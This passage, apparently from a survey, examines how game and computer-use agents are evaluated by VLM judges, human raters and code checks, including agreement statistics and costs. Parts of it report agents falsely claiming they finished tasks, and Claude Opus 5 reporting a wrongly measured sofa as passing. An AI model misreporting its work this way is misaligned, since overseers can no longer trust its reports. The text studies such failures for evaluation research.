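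|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

A description of a good attempt seems to help mainly when the model writes it before seeing the recording. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized 47% of the failures on the web tasks without a description, and 49% when it wrote the description and the verdict in a single call that included the recording. With two calls and nearly the same prompts, it recognized 67%, and a special prompt for the first call raised this to 71%. In a single call, the model apparently fits its description of a good attempt to the attempt it has just seen.

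The description doesn't have to be very good. One from a weaker model gave 69%, and one with random noise mixed in gave 68%. That makes the method cheap to use, but it's unclear how much the description's content matters. This could be tested by giving the judge a description of an unrelated task. If the judge still recognized many more failures, the method would mostly be making it stricter.

Some of the improvement comes from strictness. The judge with the description rejected some runs that the scripts accepted, such as one where the agent bought the first product listed, which happened to be the cheapest. A careful person might reject that run too. In another case, the user would accept an answer for either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge wrongly required a comparison of both.

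Andrade and colleagues didn't test the method on game recordings. It should suit tasks like the snow golem, which have a definite result and a few necessary steps. It looks riskier for open-ended tasks, where the description, like a rubric, may leave out a valid approach. The researchers reduce this risk by prompting the judge to use the description selectively, but that depends on the judge correctly identifying which parts to ignore.

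AutoEval's rubric already serves a similar purpose, but GPT-4o writes it without a picture of the starting situation. Including one in the prompt might help GPT-4o leave out steps that don't fit the world.

A better-prepared judge can still misread the picture. Even with the description, GPT-5 accepted 13% of the failed runs, and the remaining errors often involved problems with vision, such as miscounting. A judge that is already too strict, like Claude in most of the MiniGrid tests, might become less accurate if it had more reasons to reject a run.

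### Should the judge read the agent's text?

Many agents write out their reasoning before each action, and the software that runs them can log every action. Giving the judge this text fills in some of what the frames leave out. In OSReward, the text made verdicts more accurate on average, but the judges also tended to believe agents that wrongly said they had finished.

Judges can be too lenient even when they see little of what the agent claims. Andrade and colleagues gave their judges the screenshots and actions but not the agent's reasoning, and the judges still accepted many failed runs. The judges did see some of the agent's text, because on question-answering tasks the agent's last action contains its answer. In one such case, the judge accepted an answer that nothing in the recording supported.

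Three kinds of text can help a judge, but they are reliable about different things. Facts from the game state show what happened, and they greatly improved the judge's verdicts in MiniGrid. A log of key presses and clicks accurately records what the agent did, but not whether it worked. A judge that reads "clicked on the ladder recipe" still needs to check that the ladder appeared, and in WindowsWorld the judge sometimes skipped this check when a window covered the result. The agent's reasoning is reliable about neither, since an agent can write "I have now built the golem" when the screen shows only two blocks of snow.

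The reasoning is still useful as evidence of what the agent was trying to do, which no frame shows. If an agent writes "I'll look for a cave in that hillside" and then walks there and finds one, luck is a less likely explanation than if it had written that it was looking for sheep. This isn't proof, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what determines its actions, and it isn't available for agents like VPT, which don't write any reasoning.

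None of these studies tested the three kinds of text separately on game recordings. Researchers could have a judge score the same Minecraft runs with frames alone, then with the key presses added, then with the reasoning added too. They could also add a false closing statement that the task is complete to some failed runs and count how many verdicts change. Until then, it seems safest to have the judge reach a first verdict from the frames and action log before showing it the agent's reasoning. If the verdict then changes, the judge should have to name a frame that supports the change.

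## How well do video judges agree with human raters?

Researchers usually estimate how often a video judge goes wrong by having people score some of the same recordings and comparing their scores with the judge's. MCU and PlaySuite both include such a study, but they measure agreement in different ways, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable.

### Picking the better of two Minecraft runs

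Zheng and colleagues collected 500 recordings of agents or human players attempting 60 tasks. (An appendix describes ten recordings per task, which would make 600.) Twenty expert Minecraft players, who had all passed a quiz about the game, each spent an hour rating the recordings. For some ratings, a player watched two randomly chosen recordings of the same task and, for each dimension, picked a winner or answered "tie" or "both are bad".

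The researchers kept only the 236 pairs for which the player had picked a winner. They treated the recording that AutoEval scored higher as its prediction. The table shows F1 scores (from 0 to 100) for AutoEval with and without its written criteria, and for the older MineCLIP.

| Method | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
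| AutoEval without criteria | 100 | 73 | 53 | 49 | 100 | 75.0 |
| AutoEval with criteria | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

The criteria helped most with mining and building. Crafting remained the weakest type, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the small details a judge has to notice.

F1 is an awkward measure for pairs because one answer has to count as positive. If that answer is "A is better" and people prefer A half the time, a coin flip scores about 50. A judge that always answers A scores 67, because it catches every pair in which people prefer A. A score of 62 for crafting is therefore little evidence of skill. MineCLIP's 0 for exploring could mean that it got every pair wrong or that it always chose B.

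The individual figures are also uncertain. If the 236 pairs were spread evenly across the types, each type had about 47. A success rate of 62% on 47 pairs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Even a perfect score on 47 pairs is compatible with a true error rate of up to 6%, and a perfect score on ten pairs would be compatible with one of up to 26%.

MCU's abstract reports "91.5% alignment with human ratings". This number is the average of six F1 scores, one per dimension: 84 for task progress, 96 for action control, 86 for error recognition, 100 for creative attempts, 92 for efficiency and 91 for material usage. Task progress, the only dimension in the main results table, has the lowest score of the six.

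The 91.5% figure also excludes every pair that a player called a tie or "both are bad". These pairs are probably the hardest to judge, and there may have been many of them, since raters in the BASALT competition declared a draw in 27% to 80% of comparisons. If 30% of MCU's pairs had no winner, a judge that always picked one and was right about 84% of the decided pairs would match the players on only 59% of all pairs. Some of the decided pairs were probably easy, because they could set an expert human player against a weak agent. A figure for agent-against-agent pairs, including ties, would be more useful to a researcher comparing two agents.

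### Scoring one run at a time

The players also gave 227 ratings to single recordings, from about 50 tasks. To compare these with AutoEval's scores, Zheng and colleagues used two kinds of correlation. Pearson correlation is 1 if the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human ones, and 0 if there is no such relationship. Kendall's τ (tau) considers only the order. Taking every possible pair of recordings and ignoring ties,

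τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The researchers also reported how well two people's scores for the same recording correlated, but only for task progress and creativity.

| Dimension | Judge and people, Pearson | Judge and people, Kendall | Two people, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Action control | 0.76 | 0.67 | |
| Efficiency | 0.75 | 0.67 | |
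| Material usage | 0.70 | 0.63 | |
| Error recognition | 0.68 | 0.62 | |
| Creativity | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.69 |

On both dimensions for which human agreement was reported, the judge agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. This is better evidence for AutoEval than the 91.5% figure, though the comparison may slightly overstate the judge's agreement. The published p-values are consistent with about 100 data points for task progress and 70 for creativity, so the researchers probably averaged the ratings of each recording. An average of two ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so the judge's scores would tend to correlate with it more strongly.

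A τ of 0.71 means that the judge put about 85% of pairs in the same order as people did, close to the F1 of 84 from the paired test. The results differ more for creativity, where the τ of 0.56 corresponds to 78% of pairs but the F1 was 100. Most agents hardly try anything creative, so players may have picked a winner in only a few pairs where the difference was obvious.

Unlike the paired test, both correlations combine recordings from different tasks, some much easier than others. A judge could therefore correlate fairly well with people without looking at the video, by giving every run of an easy task 0.8 and every run of a hard one 0.1. Subtracting each task's average score before computing the correlation would show how much of the 0.78 comes from telling good runs of the same task from bad ones. Both correlations would also stay the same if the judge gave every run 0.2 more than people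 did, so neither detects a constant bias.

### Progress levels in small games

For PlaySuite, Varghese and colleagues selected 60 recordings, 45 from itch.io and 15 from PyWeek, covering all 14 of their agents. Six people labeled each recording without knowing which agent had played. The judge, Qwen3.5-9B, reported milestones as usual, and the fixed rule turned them into a level from 0 to 4.

To measure agreement among the whole group, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

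α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same recording. D_e is the same average for two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Alpha is 1 if everyone always agrees and about 0 if the ratings have nothing to do with the recordings. Because the distances are squared, a two-level disagreement counts four times as much as a one-level disagreement.

The six people had an alpha of 0.624. Adding the judge, Qwen3.5-9B, as a seventh rater lowered it to 0.605. The drop would be small even for a mediocre judge, because only 6 of the 21 possible pairs of raters include it. If D_e, the disagreement expected by chance, stayed about the same, these figures imply an alpha of roughly 0.56 between the judge and a person. A judge that assigned levels at random, in the same proportions as people, would have lowered the seven-rater alpha to about 0.45. Qwen3.5-9B's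 ratings therefore agreed with people's much more than chance would predict, but somewhat less than people's ratings agreed with each other.

Varghese and colleagues also tested three other judges on the same recordings. They report how often each judge agreed with people on nine yes-or-no milestone questions, and how often its final level was within one of a person's.

| Rater | Milestone agreement | Within one level |
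|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| Another person | | 93.0% |

The larger Qwen model did about as well as the smaller one, so the researchers kept the smaller one, which takes less compute. Gemma-4-31B was almost as accurate as the Qwen models on the milestones, with about 1.6 disagreements per recording compared with 1.4 for Qwen3.5-9B, yet its levels were much further off.

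The scoring rule probably explains this. Some of the questions, such as whether a menu appears, don't affect the level, while a single false report of a victory screen raises it to 4. Gemma may have made more of its mistakes on the questions that affect the level. Agreement figures for each milestone would show whether it did, and would be more useful to anyone choosing a judge than an average over all nine.

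### Why "within one level" can flatter a judge

On a five-level scale, a judge can be within one level of the true rating most of the time without using the video, so 90.4% agreement does not by itself show that the judge is accurate. The following proportions of true levels are invented but resemble those of a benchmark where agents do badly.

| True level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
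| Share of runs | 50% | 30% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Is an answer of 1 within one level? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A judge that always answers 1 would be within one level of the human rating in 95% of runs, more often than Qwen3.5-9B or a second person was in the real study. Two raters who assign levels at random in these proportions would be within one level of each other 77% of the time, about as often as Gemma and the human raters were.

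PlaySuite's results are close to this example. On itch.io, agents without a record of their earlier moves reached level 2 or higher in 8% to 20% of runs, according to the judge. Answering 1 for every run would therefore be within one level of the judge's verdict at least 80% of the time for each of these agents. The proportions may differ in the 60 recordings in the human study.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

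κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often two raters give the same answer, and p_e is how often they would if each answered at random but kept their usual mix of answers. The judge that always answers 1 is exactly right in 30% of runs, the same rate expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. The same correction is useful for yes-or-no questions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* warns that a judge that usually approves games can look accurate when faults are rare.

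Agreement within one level is less informative on a scale with fewer levels. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026) reports 96.7% agreement within one level between a VLM and people who scored agents' attempts as failure, partial success or success. If a level means one step on that scale, a judge that always chose "partial success" would get 100%.

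Merging rating levels has a similar effect. *WebGameBench* (2026) tests browser games made by coding agents, using an AI evaluator that plays each game instead of watching a recording. Five people reviewed 43 games, with two human tests per game. At its highest reasoning setting, the evaluator agreed with them 85% of the time about whether a game was usable, but only 50% when "excellent" was a separate category. It rated 12 games that people considered excellent as only usable. A benchmark meant to rank the best games therefore can't rely on the 85% figure.

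The most informative addition to PlaySuite would be a table of how often the judge gave each level for each level that people gave. It would show whether the judge's mistakes are mostly harmless confusions of levels 0 and 1 or include counting runs with no progress as complete.

### A repeatable score can still be wrong

*GameCraft-Bench* reran GPT-5.5 as a judge ten times on the same evidence, using simulation and card games built by two coding agents. The standard deviations, which show how much the scores varied by chance, were between 0.0036 and 0.0050 on a scale of 0 to 1. These figures appear to be for the average score of each group of games, so scores for individual games probably varied more.

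The benchmark also includes human scores for some of the same evidence, covering 13 games built by the agent Kimi-K2.6. The averages, out of 100, were as follows.

| Type of game | Games | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card games | 5 | 18.75 | 18.48 | −0.3 |
| Idle games | 4 | 32.89 | 41.65 | +8.8 |
| Racing games | 4 | 17.42 | 19.81 | +2.4 |
| All | 13 | 22.69 | 26.02 | +3.3 |

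For idle games, which largely play themselves while the player collects resources, the judge's scores were nearly nine points higher than people's. That gap is more than 17 times the largest standard deviation in the repeated runs, so averaging more runs wouldn't have closed it. The repeated runs didn't include idle games, but there is no obvious reason why their scores would vary far more from run to run.

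Even the close match on card games is partly luck, because differences on individual criteria almost canceled out in the total. The judge was about six points stricter than people on functional visuals (whether the player can read the state of the game on the screen) but more lenient on mechanics and content. The researchers call the comparison preliminary. It is too small to establish how lenient the judge is in general, but it does show that the repeated runs were a poor guide to the judge's accuracy.

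*SWE-Game* used a VLM to score the visual quality of 200 gameplay clips with a rubric. The VLM's scores had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.829 with human ratings. On a scale of 0 to 1, they differed from the human ratings by 0.103 on average, while repeated scores for the same clip had a standard deviation of 0.034. That variation would cause an average error of only about 0.03, so most of the 0.103 must come from consistent differences between the VLM and the people, or from noise in the human ratings.

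### When people disagree with each other

A judge can't agree consistently with human raters who disagree with each other. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *ManimAgent* when they evaluated a system that turns sections of scientific papers into short teaching animations. GPT-5.5 scored four frames from each scene for logical flow, layout and accuracy, and people rated the videos without knowing how the system had been set up. Across the 37 videos with both kinds of score, the Pearson correlation between them was −0.17 and the Spearman correlation was −0.20. The judge and individual raters agreed on whether a video was good enough 49% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance (kappa = −0.07).

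With 37 videos, a correlation of −0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.16, so it doesn't show that the judge tended to score worse videos higher. The human raters also answered somewhat different questions from the judge, including whether they could use the video without major changes.

More importantly, the human ratings were hardly consistent enough to test any judge. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was −0.01 for whether a video was usable. All the raters of a video gave the same answer 59.4% of the time, but most votes were positive, so this would often happen by chance. For the five quality ratings, the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when raters agree no better than chance, ranged from −0.09 to 0.33. The 54 raters came from graduate programs in relevant fields and each received an hour of training on examples,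 so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

Low human agreement limits the correlation that even an ideal judge could reach. If each person's score is the group's shared opinion plus independent random error, and two people's scores have a correlation of r, then a judge that always gave the shared opinion would have a correlation with one person of

r_max = √r

For MCU's task progress, r_max is √0.83 ≈ 0.91, and for creativity it is √0.69 ≈ 0.83. These limits are higher than the correlation between two people, which researchers often treat as the most a judge could achieve, because a second person adds random errors that an ideal judge wouldn't. AutoEval's 0.78 is close to what another player would get, but noticeably below what a judge could get. For the animations, r was close to 0 on several questions, so r_max was too.

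Measured agreement also depends on whether the judge is compared with the majority vote or with individual raters. If four out of six people prefer cave A and the judge picks cave A, it agrees with the majority but with only 67% of the individuals. Agreement with the majority is usually higher, but it hides how divided the raters were.

The right reference depends on why people disagree. PlaySuite's levels are mostly about facts, such as whether the agent entered a new area. If six people disagree, some of them probably missed something or defined "area" differently. A second look may show that the judge was right, so it is still worth looking for the correct answer even with an alpha of 0.624.

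When raters disagree about whether a cave looks good, watching the video again may not settle the question. It then makes more sense to keep all their ratings and compare the judge with the average and spread. If half the raters loved the cave and half hated it, a score near the middle is reasonable, but it doesn't show that they were split.

### How many raters and recordings are enough?

SIMA 2's evaluators collected five ratings per video, but the number needed depends on how consistent individual ratings are. If two people's ratings have a correlation of r, the reliability of an average over k people is approximately

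R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The table shows how many human raters it takes to reach a reliability of 0.8, a common target. It treats correlation, alpha and intraclass correlation as interchangeable, which is only roughly right.

| What people rated | Agreement between individuals | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Task progress in MCU | 0.83 | 1 |
| Creativity in MCU | 0.69 | 2 |
| Progress level in PlaySuite | 0.62 | 3 |
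| Flow of the animations in ManimAgent | 0.33 | 9 |
| Visual robustness of the same animations | 0.10 | 36 |

PlaySuite's six raters were more than enough by this standard. ManimAgent had only three ratings per animation, far too few to conclude much about any single video. Clearer questions would probably improve ManimAgent's ratings more than another thirty raters would.

Extra raters don't make up for a small number of recordings. PlaySuite's study has 360 possible comparisons between the judge and a person, but the six comparisons for each recording aren't independent, because an unclear video affects them all. If the sample size is taken as the 60 recordings, the margin of error for 90.4% is about 7.5 percentage points. This sample is too small to distinguish the two Qwen judges from each other, or to show that either is worse than a person on this measure. Gemma's 13-point deficit is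 more likely to be real. A margin of two points would require about 830 recordings.

A random sample may include too few rare outcomes to test how well the judge scores them. With the invented proportions above, 60 randomly chosen recordings would include about three at levels 3 and 4, and probably none in which the agent finished the game, so they would provide almost no evidence of whether the judge recognizes a victory. Researchers can expose false positives by deliberately adding recordings that the judge placed at the top levels. Victories that the judge missed are harder to find because they are scattered among many low-scoring runs.

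Two statistical tests check whether a model can replace human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each person in turn and gives the model a small advantage because it costs less. The model passes if, with this advantage, it does significantly better than at least half of the people. This test would suit PlaySuite, where the same six people rated everything.

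*AltRA-Test* (2026) is designed for studies like MCU's, in which different people rate different recordings. It tests whether a mixed group of people and models agrees about as well as a group of people alone, within a margin chosen in advance. About 100 rated items are often enough, which is affordable even though human raters cost more than a model judge. For 30 samples, Zheng and colleagues found AutoEval 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than human raters.

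Passing *AltRA-Test* means little if the human raters barely agree with each other, as with the animations, because a judge that answers at random could hardly make the agreement worse. The test also can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters, such as counting two sheep in a pen after one has escaped off camera.

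## When does a programmatic check do better?

Code has its clearest advantage on facts that have a definite answer but may not appear on screen. For example, a program that reads the animals' positions from the game state would detect that a sheep had escaped from the pen off camera.

### Reading the answer from the game

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the general case in *GameWorld* for scoring with code that reads the game's state. Text recognition, pixel rules and VLM judges all infer what happened from images, so they can introduce errors that make results harder to verify and reproduce. GameWorld instead adds JavaScript to each of its 34 browser games, which gives the scoring program direct access to fields such as the score, the player's coordinates and the number of lives left. The researchers designed 233 of these fields by hand, about seven per game, and use them to score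 170 tasks.

Each task has a starting value and a target value. After every step, the program reads the current value and updates the agent's progress:

progress = (best value so far − start) / (target − start)

If the task is to collect 20 coins and the agent has collected 5, its progress is 0.25. When the agent loses all its lives, the game restarts, but the agent keeps its best progress and its remaining steps.

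Keeping the best result so far is risky with a video judge, because one falsely detected event permanently raises the score. It is much safer when a program reads the number from memory, because repeated reads of the same value always agree. If the field is badly chosen, though, the score can be wrong in every run. Ouyang and colleagues got stable averages when they reran the whole benchmark, but repeatable scores can still be incorrect, as with the idle games in *GameCraft-Bench*.

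The method also requires access to the game. Ouyang and colleagues could choose browser games that accept an added script, while the evaluators of DeepMind's SIMA agents had to use commercial games without modifying them. The method is also hard to apply to large collections, because at seven fields per game, PlaySuite's 5,734 games would need about 40,000 fields, written for many different engines. A coding agent could probably write most of them, but someone would still have to check that each field means what its name suggests.

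Finally, every GameWorld task has a number to reach, so the benchmark is good evidence for using code on such tasks. It has little bearing on a task like decorating a cave, for which nobody knows what number to use. The distinction between code and judges is also less clear than the argument implies. GameWorld's comparison of benchmarks lists *FlashAdventure* as having verifiable evaluation, even though an AI agent checks its milestones.

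### Turning a ten-hour run into checkpoints

Open-ended play often contains parts with definite answers. *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents ten hours in Minecraft, starting with nothing, to defeat the Ender Dragon, the nearest thing the game has to a final boss. Players take many routes, but nearly all of them have to gather wood, make iron tools and enter the Nether. A separate program, hidden from the agent, reads the agent's inventory, position and in-game achievements. It records when the agent first meets each of 76 checkpoints, and the score is the percentage met.

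The length of the run is no obstacle, because the program doesn't depend on sampled frames as a video judge does.

LiveCraft also includes 70 maps made by Minecraft players, such as mazes and obstacle courses. On these, the program awards up to 100 points using signs of progress that suit the map, such as its level counters, the agent's position, or blocks the agent has placed or removed. For 20 of the maps, the researchers have a walkthrough that earns full marks, which shows that a player can satisfy every check on those maps.

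Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, use 22 milestones for a one-hour run toward opening the portal to the dragon's world. The milestones are worth from 10 points for basic resources to 300 for the last step. A program checks the true game state once per second of game time, and the agent's score S(t) is the value of the highest milestone it has reached by time t. To reward speed as well, the researchers average this score over a run of length T:

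average = (1 / 300T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt

Suppose an agent reaches a 90-point milestone after 15 minutes and gets no further. If we ignore the smaller milestones before it, the average is (90/300) × (45/60) = 0.225. An agent that takes 45 minutes to reach the same milestone gets 0.075. Because the researchers chose the point values, they also report how many runs reached each milestone.

The rule for combining checks can matter as much as their accuracy. In LiveCraft, only one ten-hour run defeated the Ender Dragon. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, had tools that automate tasks like finding a path and collecting blocks, and it played a version of the game that pauses while the agent thinks. The run scored 96.1, but Xie and colleagues didn't count it as solved because it missed three other checkpoints. A judge that knew only the instruction, "Defeat the Ender Dragon", would have called it a success. EviCraft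 counts only the highest milestone, so its rule wouldn't penalize an agent for skipping earlier ones.

### What do checkpoint scores leave out?

Neither benchmark deducts points for waste. On LiveCraft's eight shorter survival stages, with normal screen and keyboard controls, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 27.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 30.3. DeepSeek's agent died an average of 27 times per run, and Claude's died 8.6 times. Xie and colleagues report deaths separately, but someone who watched both agents would probably see a much bigger difference than 2.6 points.

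A partial score can also come entirely from preparation. In one stage, the agent has to find a stronghold, an underground structure that contains the portal. Three of the four agents never reached one but scored 50 by making and throwing Eyes of Ender, items that show the direction of a stronghold.

Programmatic checks also miss style and achievements that their designers didn't anticipate. A check for a shelter can pass a dirt box as easily as a carefully built cottage, and an agent that spent an hour building a railway would get no credit unless the railway happened to satisfy a checkpoint.

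EviCraft has a second task that partly fixes this. Agents have two hours to obtain as many different types of items as they can, in any order, so an unusual item counts even if nobody thought of it in advance. The game treats different colors of the same item as different types, so an agent could raise its count by dyeing wool. Yi and colleagues repeated the count with such variants merged and reached the same conclusions. Agents still get no credit for a building or a clever tactic.

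A correct check can also support the wrong conclusion about an agent's ability. Many Minecraft agents use a ready-made tool that mines the nearest block of a given type. The tool finds the block in the game's data, so it can lead the agent to a diamond hidden behind solid rock. With such tools, three mid-sized models obtained a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs. When Yi and colleagues limited the tools to what the agent had seen or touched, the same models got one in 32% to 40%. The inventory check was right in both cases, but a diamond was much better evidence of searching when the tools were limited. Video could help distinguish the two, since an agent that tunnels straight to ore it has never seen looks suspicious.

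Scoring checkpoints with code doesn't explain failure either. On the ten-hour task, again with normal controls, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met one checkpoint out of 76. The agent gave up after 161 of its 600 minutes, but the count alone doesn't show whether it stopped early or lacked skill. When the game paused between its moves, it used all ten hours and scored 15.8, close to two of the other three agents. To find out why runs failed, Xie and colleagues had an AI agent read the run records, the final messages and excerpts of the play. Among 224 runs with normal controls, it gave the main cause as getting lost in 65, stopping early in 55 and dying in 50.

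### Checks that need only the screen

Code that can't access the game state can still look for fixed signs on the screen. The evaluation of the first SIMA agent used this method mainly in No Man's Sky and Valheim, which display text for many events, such as picking up wood. Text recognition takes little compute and doesn't require judging how well the agent played, but many games show little text.

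For *VideoGameBench*, Zhang and colleagues match pictures instead of words. They took images of checkpoints, such as the end of a level, from YouTube walkthroughs. A program reduces each image to a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that barely changes when the picture changes slightly. It also hashes every frame of the agent's play and counts the bits that differ from the checkpoint hashes. By default, fewer than 12 differing bits counts as a match.

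The score depends on when the furthest matched checkpoint appears in the walkthrough. In Kirby's Dream Land, the walkthrough takes about 19 minutes and reaches the first checkpoint after about 55 seconds, so an agent that gets there scores 4.8%. This was as far as any of the tested models got in that game.

The program compares every frame, so it can't miss an event between samples, but it can still miss one if the pictures don't match closely enough. For example, Kirby's health bar may differ from the one in the walkthrough, or the two videos may have different proportions. In The Incredible Machine, a puzzle game, the sign that a level is complete covers only a small part of the screen, so the hash of the whole frame hardly changes. The researchers tune the threshold by hand and use 6 to 8 bits for Kirby. A higher threshold finds more real matches but also accepts more false ones.

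As with a video judge, the risk of a false event grows with the number of frames. A Game Boy shows about 60 frames per second, or 18,000 in five minutes. If each frame had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of a false match, about 16% of five-minute runs would contain at least one. A false match with a late checkpoint would be especially harmful, because only the furthest checkpoint counts.

The method also relies on games with a fixed path. When a player beats a gym leader in Pokémon Red, the screen looks nearly the same however the player got there. Minecraft has no such standard screen, since each player can have a different world and view it from any angle. GameVerse also starts from walkthroughs, but its VLM compares the agent's play with a written description of each milestone, so a different health bar is unlikely to cause an error, although the VLM can misread the scene in other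 ways.

### Code makes mistakes too

The SIMA Team had to correct its own screen checks, which in an earlier version reported success as soon as they detected the right text. If the task was to open a certain menu, an agent pressing keys at random could pass by opening it for an instant. In *SIMA 2*, the text has to stay on the screen for several seconds on tasks where this makes sense. This favors agents that open the menu and then stop because they consider the task done.

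The new rule also makes it less likely that a single misread frame counts as a success. But an agent that opens the menu, finds what it needs and closes it quickly may now fail. For some tasks, the team limits how many actions the agent may take after finishing. These checks measure whether the agent stops once it has finished, as well as whether it did what it was told. The first SIMA agent scored lower on the new tests than on the old ones. Some of the new tasks were harder, so the stricter rules may explain only part of the drop.

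Time limits also cause failures that a viewer might not count as failures. Some tasks allowed as little as three seconds, and experienced human players often ran out of time, so the team reports human results with and without the limit. Having people attempt the tasks is also a good way to find broken checks. If several experts can't pass a simple task with unlimited time, the check's code is probably at fault.

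### Assigning each task to a method

SIMA 2's three kinds of evaluation divide the tasks like this:

| Method | When it applies | Where the team uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Code reads the game state | The game exposes the relevant facts | Three research environments and Minecraft |
| Code reads the screen and the agent's key presses | Success leaves a sign that fixed rules can detect | Eight commercial games |
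| Five people rate each video | Neither kind of check is easy to write | Six of those eight games |

Six games appear in both of the last two rows, so the team doesn't assign a whole game to one method. In Valheim, for example, text recognition can confirm that the agent collected wood, but people would have to judge whether it had piled up rocks to mark a spot. A Gemini model also scores attempts when SIMA 2 trains itself, but it isn't part of this evaluation.

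SIMA 2 had about twice the success rate of the first SIMA agent on both the automatically scored and the human-scored tasks. This is encouraging, but code and people scored different tasks, so the result doesn't show that they would agree about the same video.

### Comparing code with people who watch

*MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares programmatic checks with vision-language model judges on the same runs. Its benchmark consists of Minecraft tasks with one to four steps, and the instructions leave out some of these steps. A program checks each step with simple rules that, for example, test whether the agent holds a certain item, test whether it is near a place and facing it, or count the objects inside a box-shaped area.

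A group of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the tasks and rules. People then watched Claude attempt each task to check whether the task made sense and the rules were right. They approved 813 of 1,039 tasks, or 78%. When a single AI agent did all the writing, people approved only 44%. Reviewers could reject a task for several reasons, so fewer than 22% may have had a faulty rule. Even a rule that runs exactly as written can test the wrong thing, so a person needs to check it. For example, if the task is to kill a sheep and the rule counts the sheep in a box, a sheep that wanders out of the box would count as a success.

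For the main comparison, people watched Claude's runs and rated them from 1 to 5. The average rating was near 4 for runs in which the program counted every step as complete, and below 3 for runs in which it counted none. Ju and colleagues conclude that the program's rules are a reliable substitute for human judgment.

The evidence is weaker than that. Two averages can be about a point apart even if people and the program disagreed on many runs, and a correlation across individual runs would be more informative. People had also screened the rules by watching the same model play, so the rules may work less well for an agent that approaches the tasks differently.

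MCU compares a VLM with people, and *GridWM-Judge* compares VLMs with a simulator. A study that scores the same game rollouts by code, by VLM and by people still seems to be missing. Outside games, Andrade and colleagues come close, with scripts, VLM judges and human labels for web tasks, although the human labels cover a separate set of runs. All three scores for the same game event would help explain disagreements:

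| Code | VLM | People | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | The VLM missed the event |
| No | Yes | No | The VLM reported something that didn't happen |
| Yes | No | No | The event happened off screen, or the rule is too lenient |
| No | Yes | Yes | The rule leaves out a valid approach, or the video hides a failure |

LiveCraft would suit such a study because its program already records when the agent first meets each checkpoint. People could watch a short stretch of video around each of those times instead of ten hours. They would also need to check the moments when only the VLM reported an event.

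### What does each method cost?

MCU's judge was 8.1 times cheaper and 4.8 times faster than people. PlaySuite's judge rates about 277 five-minute videos per GPU-hour, at least 23 times as many as a person, who can watch at most 12 an hour at normal speed. One GPU could rate a recording of each of the benchmark's 5,734 games in less than a day. People would need about 478 hours to rate each video once, and about 2,400 hours to rate each one five times, as in SIMA 2's evaluation.

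Code costs almost nothing per run but takes work to set up. If a programmer charges F dollars to write the checks for one game, and another method costs c dollars per run, code becomes cheaper after

n = F / c

runs of that game. As an illustration, suppose the checks take four hours at $50 an hour, so F is $200. If raters earn $15 an hour, five ratings of a five-minute video cost $6.25, and code pays for itself after 32 runs. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, PlaySuite's judge costs about one cent per video, and code would need roughly 20,000 runs. Researchers who could use a judge this cheap should write code because it is more accurate, since it probably won't save them money.

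A judge also has a setup cost, because people have to test it. PlaySuite had six raters label 60 recordings. If each recording lasted five minutes and every rater watched all of them, the labeling would take about 30 hours and cost $450 at $15 an hour. The test result, however, applies to thousands of games.

Playing often costs far more than judging. In VideoGameBench, Zhang and colleagues let an agent spend up to $30 on model time without reaching a new checkpoint before stopping the run. A one-cent verdict adds little to that, and even a much more expensive judge could be affordable.

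### Sending each criterion to the right evidence

A single task can involve both facts and quality, and researchers can check each differently. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that build scenes in the 3D modeling program Blender. The benchmark has 223 tasks with 2,651 yes-or-no criteria. A VLM judges 1,107 of these from pictures and video, including eight views that another AI agent chooses to show the relevant details. The other 1,544 concern things that pictures can't reliably show, such as exact dimensions, so an AI agent opens the Blender project and inspects it with software tools.

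This helped catch an error in a sofa that was supposed to have wooden legs 150 millimeters long, plus casters (small wheels). Claude Opus 5 built 102-millimeter legs on 48-millimeter casters, measured the total as 150 millimeters, and reported that its work had passed. The inspecting agent measured only the wood and failed the sofa. A picture would probably not have revealed the error, and Claude's own measurement was exact but wrongly included the casters.

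Pictures can catch other mistakes if they show the scene from enough angles. When asked for a scene with two people inspecting a field, GPT-6 Astra pasted in flat photographs of people. They looked fine from the camera position it had chosen but vanished when viewed from the side.

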